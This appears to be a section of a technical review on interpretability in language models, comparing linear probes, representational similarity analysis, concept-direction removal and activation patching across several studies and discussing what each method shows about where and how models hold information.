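The clearest disagreement comes from *Beyond Language* (Yuan and Su, 2026). Yuan and Su wrote prompts about 18 reasoning concepts, such as finding a greatest common divisor or inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P". Each concept had three instances, each written in English, Chinese, French, Python and mathematical notation, and as a structured list of steps. They ran the resulting 324 prompts through five models with up to 8 billion parameters.

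The RSA used the last token's hidden state and tested two hypotheses, one for shared concepts and one for shared forms. A probe was also trained to identify the concept from prompts in one form and tested on prompts in another, where guessing would give 5.6% accuracy. The last two columns of the table show the concept analyses repeated with only ten directions in each hidden state.

| Model | RSA, concept | RSA, form | Probe (%) | RSA, concept, ten directions | Probe, ten directions (%) |
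|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.100 | 0.430 | 32.7 | 0.317 | 52.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.126 | 0.501 | 52.8 | 0.357 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.150 | 0.485 | 59.8 | 0.367 | 68.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.200 | 0.529 | 60.3 | 0.366 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.165 | 0.525 | 53.9 | 0.368 | 71.9 |

The probe transfers well between forms, though one might conclude from RSA alone that these models hardly represent the concepts. Yuan and Su explain that form determines most of the distances and that the concepts occupy only a few directions. A real layer thus behaves like the two-unit layer with a = 3 and b = 1, with form in place of length and concept in place of slope.

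The RSA scores also exaggerate the gap, because the two hypotheses have different maximum scores. Yuan and Su used Spearman's rank correlation with a yes-or-no hypothesis. If no two distances are equal, the score is

(2A − 1) √(3p(1 − p)),

where p is the share of pairs that match and A is the probability that a random matching pair is closer together than a random non-matching pair. Each prompt shares its concept with 17 of the other 323 prompts and its form with 53 of them. Even a perfect result, with A = 1, would therefore score only 0.39 for concept and 0.64 for form.

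Solving for A gives a fairer comparison. In Mistral-7B, two prompts with the same concept were closer than two with different concepts about 76% of the time, compared with 91% for form. Form still dominates, but the concept score of 0.200 is about half its maximum, not a fifth.

To find the ten directions, Yuan and Su averaged the hidden states for each concept over all forms and instances, then took the ten directions in which the 18 averages varied most. Within these directions, form had almost no effect on the distances in four of the five models. In Mistral, A for concepts rose to 97%. Choosing the directions this way uses the concept labels, so it is a kind of fitting, and some increase would occur even if the labels were random.

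The researchers tested for this by leaving out some concepts when they chose the directions. With three concepts left out, Mistral's RSA score for those concepts was 0.42, compared with 0.366 for all 18. These scores aren't directly comparable, because with only three concepts a larger share of pairs match, which raises the maximum score to 0.81. The score of 0.42 corresponds to A = 76%, the same as in the full hidden states. With nine concepts left out, A was 81%. In Mistral, the ten directions therefore help much less with new concepts than the raw scores suggest.

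Shared content may have helped both methods. The same three instances of each concept appeared in every form, so a probe could have learned to associate particular numbers or objects with a concept. A stricter test would train the probe on two instances in one form and test it on the third instance in another form.

Yuan and Su also intervened on the models by replacing the ten concept directions with those from the same concept in another form. This preserved 90–96% of the ten most likely next tokens, while replacing the whole hidden state preserved only 44–56%. But replacing ten random directions preserved about 99%, so a stable output doesn't by itself show that the model uses a direction. Removing the concept directions is a more direct test. The resulting divergence between the output probabilities was 0.05 to 0.43, compared with 0.70 to 2.02 after removing five directions that encoded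 form.

### Idioms in two small models

Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?*, compared 20 ordinary sentences with 20 idiomatic ones, such as "bite the bullet". They used two models of about a billion parameters each, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states over tokens and kept the 15 units that contributed most to the main directions of variation. They trained a logistic regression on these units and measured the distance between the averages of the two classes.

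In Llama, the two methods broadly agreed. Probe accuracy peaked at 97.5% between layers 12 and 16, and the distance peaked at layer 16. In Gemma, probe accuracy was highest at the input, at 85%, and fell to near chance by the end of the model. The distance mostly grew until layer 25, then dropped sharply at the output. Bollepally and colleagues suggest that Gemma increasingly encodes the distinction in a nonlinear way.

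A simpler explanation is that the hidden states grew. The researchers report no rescaling of the distances, which grow with the hidden states even if the classes become no easier to separate. Even two random groups of 20 sentences would have different averages. The expected squared distance between the class averages is

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + (1/20 + 1/20)V,

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the true class averages and V is the total variance within a class. The second term grows with the hidden states even if the first is zero. A normalisation step after the last layer could also explain the sudden drop. Shuffling the class labels and recomputing the distance at each layer would test this, but they shuffled labels only for the probe.

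The probe's accuracy may also have declined because it had access to only 15 of Gemma's 1,152 units, chosen for how much they varied and not for their relation to idioms. In the two-unit layer with a = 3, keeping only the unit that varies most would preserve length and discard slope. The probe's low accuracy therefore doesn't show that a linear probe on the whole hidden state would fail.

With 40 sentences, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about six percentage points. The input vectors contain no context, so the 85% accuracy at Gemma's input must come from the words themselves. Both methods may be detecting differences in vocabulary or sentence form as much as idiomatic meaning.

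### Correct answers to multiple-choice questions

*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied two question sets that mostly require knowledge (BioMixQA and SciQ) and two that mostly require reasoning (LogiQA and MathQA). The researchers trained probes to predict the correct option from the last hidden state before the answer, in versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 3 with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

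On the knowledge questions, accuracy rose through the middle and later layers of all three models. On the reasoning questions, Llama and OLMo stayed near the accuracy of always choosing the most common option. Qwen beat that baseline by 18 percentage points on LogiQA and 11 on MathQA, compared with 22 and 69 points on the two sets of knowledge questions. The knowledge and reasoning questions had used different prompt templates, so the researchers ran all four sets with both templates. Accuracy was still higher on the knowledge questions with either template.

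The similarity analysis added either the correct answer or a wrong one to each question, calculated the cosine similarity between the two resulting hidden states, and subtracted the average similarity of random pairs. The hidden states for correct and wrong answers were generally further apart for the knowledge questions. The analysis compares only the two versions of each question, so it is not RSA with a hypothesis matrix.

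Both methods ranked the two kinds of task in the same order, but this is weak evidence of a common cause. The probe's input contained all the options before the model answered, whereas the similarity analysis used texts that already contained an answer. Two texts can be far apart simply because their words differ. Wang and colleagues note that wrong answers to factual questions often name different things, while wrong answers to reasoning questions are often near misses with similar wording. A layer can be used to identify correctness only if right and wrong answers differ there in a way that is consistent across questions, and average similarity doesn't show whether they do.

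Low probe accuracy on the reasoning questions is also ambiguous, partly because the models might not have computed the answer before writing any intermediate steps.

This study also found that measurements of last-token hidden states can seem to describe the task but depend strongly on how the prompt ends. The researchers ranked 24 benchmarks by how many units in Qwen's early layers were close to zero. When they added the same short ending to every prompt, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.37 with the original.

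### The same function with different similarities

A network can also change its similarities without changing what it computes. Suppose a layer's hidden state h passes through a linear map W. Replacing h with Ah and W with WA⁻¹, where A is any invertible matrix, leaves the result the same:

WA⁻¹Ah = Wh.

In the two-unit layer, A could divide the length unit by three and multiply the slope unit by three, which changes a = 3 and b = 1 to a = 1 and b = 3. The noise-free RSA score for slope then rises from 0.11 to 0.99, while an unpenalised probe refitted to the new layer is exactly as accurate as before.

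*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses this freedom in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps. In the less constrained solutions, RSA correlations between networks fluctuated unpredictably as the hidden states changed, even when the networks computed the same function. Two other kinds of solution were constrained enough to allow only one similarity matrix each, so RSA gave stable scores. But the two matrices differed even for the same function.

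Nonlinear networks have less of this freedom, but similar mismatches occur. Lampinen reports that, under RSA, a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained on only the easy feature and very different from one trained on only the hard feature.

### Agreements and disagreements

The table covers the studies that applied both a trained probe and a similarity measure. Where the methods agree, the last column gives reasons the agreement might not be independent evidence.

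| Study and data | Similarity result | Probe result | Agreement | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrupała and colleagues, whole utterances | Trained well above untrained | Trained well above untrained | Yes | Learning, but averaging also removes information from untrained recurrent networks |
| Chrupała and colleagues, frames, transformer | Weak, little effect of training | Clear effect of training | No | Few pairs share a phoneme; phonemes may not be prominent |
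| Chrupała and colleagues, frames, recurrent networks | Weak, little effect of training | Little effect of training | On training only | Random recurrent networks already make phonemes readable |
| Lepori and McCoy, verbs and pronouns | Correct noun above other noun | No better than always answering "no" | No | The probe adds the two vectors' contributions and can't match them |
| Yousefi and colleagues, lines | Rises with more points, except in the first layer | Same | Yes | Better encoding of slope, or a shared confound such as number size |
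| Yuan and Su, concepts | 0.10 to 0.20 | 33% to 60%, with chance at 5.6% | No | Form dominates the distances; the maximum RSA score is only 0.39 |
| Bollepally and colleagues, Llama | Distance greatest at the last layer | Highest in layers 12 to 16 | Broadly | A real class difference, possibly in wording |
| Bollepally and colleagues, Gemma | Distance mostly grows until layer 25 | Falls towards chance | No | Growing hidden states; a probe limited to 15 units |
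| Wang and colleagues, answers | Right and wrong answers further apart on knowledge questions | More accurate on knowledge questions | On the order of tasks | Task differences, or the wording of wrong answers |

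## What supports a claim about where information is held

A researcher might conclude from a probe or a similarity score that the slope of a line is held in layer 20. This could mean that the slope is present, accessible, prominent or used there. Each of these claims needs different evidence, and they may be true of different layers in the same network.

### Presence in every layer

For a variable that the prompt determines, presence is nearly automatic. Write P for the prompt and H_ℓ for all the hidden states in layer ℓ together. Each layer is a fixed function of the layer before, so by the data processing inequality

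I(z; P) ≥ I(z; H_1) ≥ I(z; H_2) ≥ …

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show that for BERT's output the inequality becomes an equality under one assumption. If no two sentences produce the same output, then some function turns the output back into the sentence. Applying that function can't add information either, so

I(z; P) ≥ I(z; BERT(P)) ≥ I(z; BERT⁻¹(BERT(P))) = I(z; P),

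and all the terms must be equal. The same argument works for any layer that gives different prompts different hidden states. With eight equally common slopes, every such layer contains log₂ 8 = 3 bits about the slope, and so do the vectors that enter the first layer. Even an untrained network would pass this test.

The assumption is mild in theory, because there are far more possible vectors than sentences. But Pimentel and colleagues ignore that computers store numbers with limited precision, and the three bits could lie in digits too small to affect any later layer.

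If a probe has access to every token position and its accuracy climbs from chance at layer 2 to 95% at layer 15, the format of the information about the slope changed between those layers, but no new information about it entered the network. Most probes use a single position, where the amount of information can also grow with depth. Rising accuracy at the last token may therefore reflect information arriving at that position, a change of format, or both.

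Pimentel and colleagues also tried to measure directly how much information a representation contains, using the best of 50 neural-network probes for each estimate. They compared a multilingual BERT with FastText on parts of speech in 11 languages. A word's hidden state in BERT should identify the word, so it can't contain less information about part of speech than the word's fixed FastText vector does. Yet the estimate for BERT was higher in only five languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. The probes had missed some of the information, so the estimates partly measured how easy it was to learn.

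### Different best layers

The three versions of the two-unit layer can be treated as successive layers of one network, with the length signal a at 3, 1 and 1 and the slope signal b at 1, 1 and 3. Without noise, a probe is perfect at every layer while the RSA score rises from 0.11 to 0.99, so only RSA gives a reason to prefer the third layer. With noise, the probe also does best at the third layer, but only by about two percentage points. That is roughly the standard error with 51 test prompts, so an experiment could easily rank the first layer highest.

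Both results are correct, since the probe measures accessibility and RSA measures prominence. But neither curve shows where the network computed the slope. The network can get from the first layer to the second just by cancelling two-thirds of the length signal, and from the second to the third just by adding twice the slope signal it already has. The RSA score rises at both steps, although neither step adds information about the line.

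### Onset, peak and persistence

If layer 5 of a 32-layer model adds the slope to the residual stream, a probe may recover it at every layer from 5 to 32. The probe's performance could peak at almost any of those layers, depending on noise.

A researcher should report the onset (the first layer where the score clearly exceeds a control) separately from the peak. They should also report persistence, the range of layers over which the score stays high, because it can differ between methods. Suppose later layers raise the length signal from 3 to 10 and leave the slope signal at 1. Without noise, a linear probe for slope stays perfect, but the RSA score for slope falls from 0.11 to 0.01. Someone looking only at the RSA curve would think the slope information had almost disappeared, when only the length signal had changed.

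A researcher can look for the layer that first added the slope to the residual stream by probing the terms that each layer's attention and MLP add, instead of the running sum. This narrows the search but may not identify the layer, because a layer can also add a second copy of information already in the stream.

### Token positions and units

Claims about token position have a similar problem. A left-to-right model might compute the slope at the second point's position and copy it to the final token several layers later. A probe on the final token would then find the layer where the slope arrives rather than the earlier layer where the model computes it. Probing every combination of layer and position would show the earlier appearance, but would require correcting for many more comparisons.

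Within one hidden state, the information may be in a single unit or spread over thousands. In the two-unit layer with a = 3 and b = 1, one unit contains the slope. Rotating the layer by 45 degrees gives two new units,

u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2,

each of which mixes slope with length. Neither new unit can classify more than 75% of noise-free prompts with a single threshold, while a probe on both units still gets every prompt right. The rotation changes no distances, so it doesn't affect RSA on Euclidean distances either.

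Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, measured how localised information is by comparing layers at two levels. For individual units, they averaged each unit's highest correlation with any single unit in another layer. For whole representations, they used CKA and versions of canonical correlation. Comparing the two-unit layer with its rotated copy gives a unit-level score of about 0.63 and a CKA of 1.

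In ELMo, BERT, GPT-2 and other models of that period, whole representations were fairly similar across architectures, but individual units were not. Subtracting a whole-representation score from the unit-level score gave a measure of localisation, which mostly rose with depth. This measure doesn't use any task variable, so a high value doesn't show that a layer stores slope in a few units. Comparing the best single unit with a probe on the whole layer would test more directly whether it does.

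### Comparing probes with the model's answers

If a probe finds a variable but the model fails a task that requires it, the model may not be using what it encodes. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with prompts on Latin sermons by Augustine. The task was to rank phrases from the same sermon as a given phrase, so that those an expert had marked as parallel to it came first. A perfect ranking scores 1. On a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the probe scored 0.93 and prompting scored 0.18.

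The gap is weak evidence of unused knowledge. Parallel phrases are usually close together in the sermon, and ranking them by distance alone scored 0.98. Hidden states can reflect that closeness, but the prompt listed its 20 candidates in random order to conceal it. The prompted score was also no better than guessing. With one correct candidate among 20, a random ranking scores on average

(1/20)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20) = 0.18.

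The small Llama model may have failed to follow a complicated instruction. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.90 when prompted, so the phrases contain enough information to solve the task, but this doesn't show that the Llama model extracts it. On matching stories that illustrate the same proverb, the Llama model scored about 0.35 with both the probe and the prompt.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) report a larger gap in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. On a bracket-matching task, a probe on Gemma-2-9B identified the number of open brackets with 82.0% accuracy, but the model answered no questions correctly when it wrote out its reasoning. The researchers conclude that Gemma encodes the right state but can't turn it into an answer. However, they corrupted the written reasoning by inserting errors in the bracket count, which suggests that the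 count appeared in the text. The probe may therefore have picked it up from the preceding words.

The corruption test gave clearer evidence about whether the model uses its written reasoning. On a logic task, Gemma was 99.0% accurate, and corrupting its written reasoning made it more confident in the correct answer on average, so the answer didn't depend on that reasoning in the expected way. But the test changed the text and not the hidden states, so it can't show which layer holds the information.

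### Removing what a probe finds

A direct test of use removes the variable from the hidden state and checks whether the output changes. If a probe has weights w, subtracting the component of h along w,

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w,

makes the probe's weighted sum zero for every prompt. In the two-unit layer, w points along the slope unit, so this changes both (3, 1) and (3, −1) to (3, 0). Steep and shallow lines then look the same.

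In a larger layer, a new probe can often recover the variable from other directions. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained a probe, removed its directions, and repeated this with new probes until one was at most one point better than always guessing the most common label. They applied this to BERT's last layer and measured how well the model could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT predicted 94% of words correctly before any removal.

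| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal (%) | Word accuracy, property removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
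| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The evidence that BERT uses a property is strongest for part of speech, where removing that information reduced accuracy far more than removing random directions did. The results for dependencies provide little evidence, because BERT's hidden states have only 768 units and random removal was almost as harmful. Probes could find phrase boundaries in the last layer, but removing them didn't reduce accuracy, so they weren't necessary for predicting words.

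Elazar and colleagues report almost no correlation between how accurately a probe detects a property and how much damage removing that property causes. But they tested only six properties and removed very different numbers of directions for each, so the result doesn't rule out a relationship. The individual comparisons are more convincing than the correlation.

In these tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about the 12 parts of speech cut accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while random removal cut it only to 54.6%. Accuracy fell most on grammatical words. It dropped from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners such as "the", but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. This would be expected if BERT uses part of speech to decide what kind of word is missing.

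Probe accuracy was often a poor guide to the layers where removing information did the most damage. When the word was visible, probes identified its part of speech with over 80% accuracy in every layer, but removing that information was most harmful at layer 11 of 12. When the word was hidden, probes became accurate only towards the last layers, but removal was most harmful around layer 3 and at layer 12.

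Later layers could also restore what the researchers had removed, perhaps from a nonlinear form that the procedure left behind. When they removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, probe accuracy in later layers fell by only 6 to 13 points. Probe accuracy that stays flat across layers may therefore reflect repeated reconstruction as well as storage in the residual stream.

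### Transplanting a task

Activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, is another way to test whether the model uses the information. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) used it to study in-context learning, where a model infers a task from examples in the prompt. For example, given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", the model should answer "Yellow".

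In one experiment, researchers ran the model on examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and saved the hidden state of the last arrow at layer L. They ran the model again on a different query without examples, and replaced the arrow's hidden state at layer L with the saved one. The dummy query kept the saved state from containing the answer to the real query, and leaving out the examples kept later layers from attending to them.

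Across 18 simple tasks and models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy the models reached with examples. Without examples or a transplant, accuracy was 10–20%. Another test combined examples of one task in the prompt with a transplanted vector from a different task. When the examples asked for the next letter of the alphabet and the vector was for capitalising letters, the model capitalised correctly 77% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, it performed the vector's task with 78% and 95% accuracy.

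These results show that one hidden state can determine which task the model performs, even when the examples demonstrate a different one, but not that the task is held only in that state. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that later studies got better results by combining hidden states from several layers and several arrow tokens.

Hendel and colleagues chose the layer L by trying different layers on a development set, and accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in Llama models of different sizes. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) selected layers in a similar way, with 100 trials at each layer. High accuracy at a layer requires both that the vector already contains the task and that enough layers remain to apply it to the query. Accuracy can therefore fall after the peak even if a probe could still identify the task perfectly.

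Patching can also target the individual heads in an attention layer, each of which computes its own weights over the text and adds a separate vector to the residual stream. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) measured how much copying each head's output into a prompt with scrambled examples raised the probability of the correct answer. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the ten heads with the largest effects were mostly in the early-middle layers. The sum of these heads' average outputs for a task is called a function vector.

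Linear functions may be harder to transplant than word tasks. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (Saglam, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested earlier methods, including function vectors, on a small transformer trained to infer mathematical functions from examples. The methods failed to preserve the task when prompts were longer than those in training. Training a separate weight for every attention head worked better. Those weights identify a combination of heads that can produce the right output, but the model may not normally combine them that way.

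### Causal components and similar components

In the most direct comparison of RSA with patching, the two methods identified similar layers but different heads. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) used 1,050 prompts about seven relations, such as opposites and plurals. Each relation appeared in open-ended English questions, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. The study ranked heads by patching and, separately, by RSA with a hypothesis that grouped prompts by relation regardless of format.

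The two scores, averaged over the heads in each layer, varied similarly with depth. The table shows how many heads the two rankings shared. The last column shows the overlap expected if the rankings were unrelated, given the number of heads in each model.

| Model | Shared in top 20 | Shared in top 100 | Expected by chance in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 6 | 2 |
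| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1 | 13 | 2 |

Opiełka and colleagues describe the function-vector heads and the heads selected by RSA as largely distinct. The highest-ranked heads are, but the longer lists overlap at least three times as much as expected by chance (roughly, for the smaller models), so the two properties are related. Even so, patching across formats identified the function-vector heads and not the ones RSA had selected.

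The causal heads may still encode the relation in a form that a probe could read. Their outputs clustered by format, with an average similarity of 0.90 within a format type. Format could therefore be masking the relation in their RSA scores, as it did in Yuan and Su's study. Training a probe on those heads' outputs would test this.

The researchers also added the two kinds of vector to prompts that mixed examples of opposites with translations into French. For "salty", a function vector from English open-ended prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points in Llama 3.1 70B. A function vector from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. The vector built from the RSA heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 points when taken from English prompts and by 35 when taken from multiple-choice prompts. The RSA heads can therefore influence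 the answer, although they had little effect in prompts without examples. Patching heads one at a time may miss heads that matter only in combination.

Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) located a task by blocking attention rather than copying vectors. They asked four models to translate between English and French, and blocked attention to the instructions and examples from a chosen layer onwards. If translation still worked, it no longer required attention to that context in the later layers.

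Blocking attention to the context from the earliest layers onward left translation quality near zero. When the block began later, quality rose steeply through the middle layers, in places by more than 20 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation. It levelled off at around layer 25 of 32 in GPT-Neo, layers 15 to 20 of 30 in BLOOM, and layers 13 to 15 of 32 in the Llama models. Blocking attention to the whole input, including the sentence to be translated, still reduced quality until much later layers. The models had therefore identified the task before they finished using the sentence.

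Sia and colleagues also switched off attention in one layer at a time. In Llama 7B, quality fell most when the layer was around 15 to 18, close to where quality had risen most steeply in the blocking experiment. In GPT-Neo, switching off attention in any single layer after about layer 15 had little effect, although blocking the context from a given layer onward remained harmful until about layer 25. Several layers could probably perform the same function, so testing them one at a time would have missed their joint importance.

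### Errors in interventions

An intervention with no effect is weak evidence that a model doesn't use the targeted information, as GPT-Neo shows. If a network has two copies of the slope and can use either, removing one doesn't change its output. Removing the linear encoding of a variable can also leave a nonlinear encoding that the model uses.

An intervention that changes the output may have changed more than intended. If 90% of steep prompts are long and 90% of shallow ones are short, a probe can still predict the slope with 90% accuracy from length after the slope unit is removed. The procedure of Elazar and colleagues would then remove length too, which could be what damages the output. They acknowledged this problem and tested for it by giving the model the correct labels and retraining the final step. This restored word accuracy to 97% for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74% for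 dependencies, so removing dependency information had probably destroyed other information too.

Removal can also create hidden states that no prompt produces, such as (3, 0) in the two-unit layer. Removing random directions controls for the number of directions lost, but not for every way the new states may be unusual. Copying the slope unit from a real prompt avoids this problem here, because changing (3, −1) to (3, 1) gives the usual state for a long prompt about a steep line. Copying the whole hidden state from a short prompt would change length as well.

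As with RSA, reporting the best of many analyses can inflate the result. Opiełka and colleagues tried several strengths and numbers of heads for their vectors and reported the best combination for each model.

For a numerical variable, a researcher can make the test stricter by predicting how much the model's answer should change. Yousefi and colleagues' sample line has slope 20 and passes through (0.86, 22.2), so y = 45 at x = 2. Suppose a researcher changes only the slope in the hidden state, from 20 to 10. If the model multiplies the slope by x and adds a stored intercept of 5, its answer should become 25. If it starts from the point (0.86, 22.2) and moves along the line, its answer should become 33.6. Either result would support the claim that the model uses the slope at that layer and would suggest how, but a wrong answer that matched neither prediction would not.
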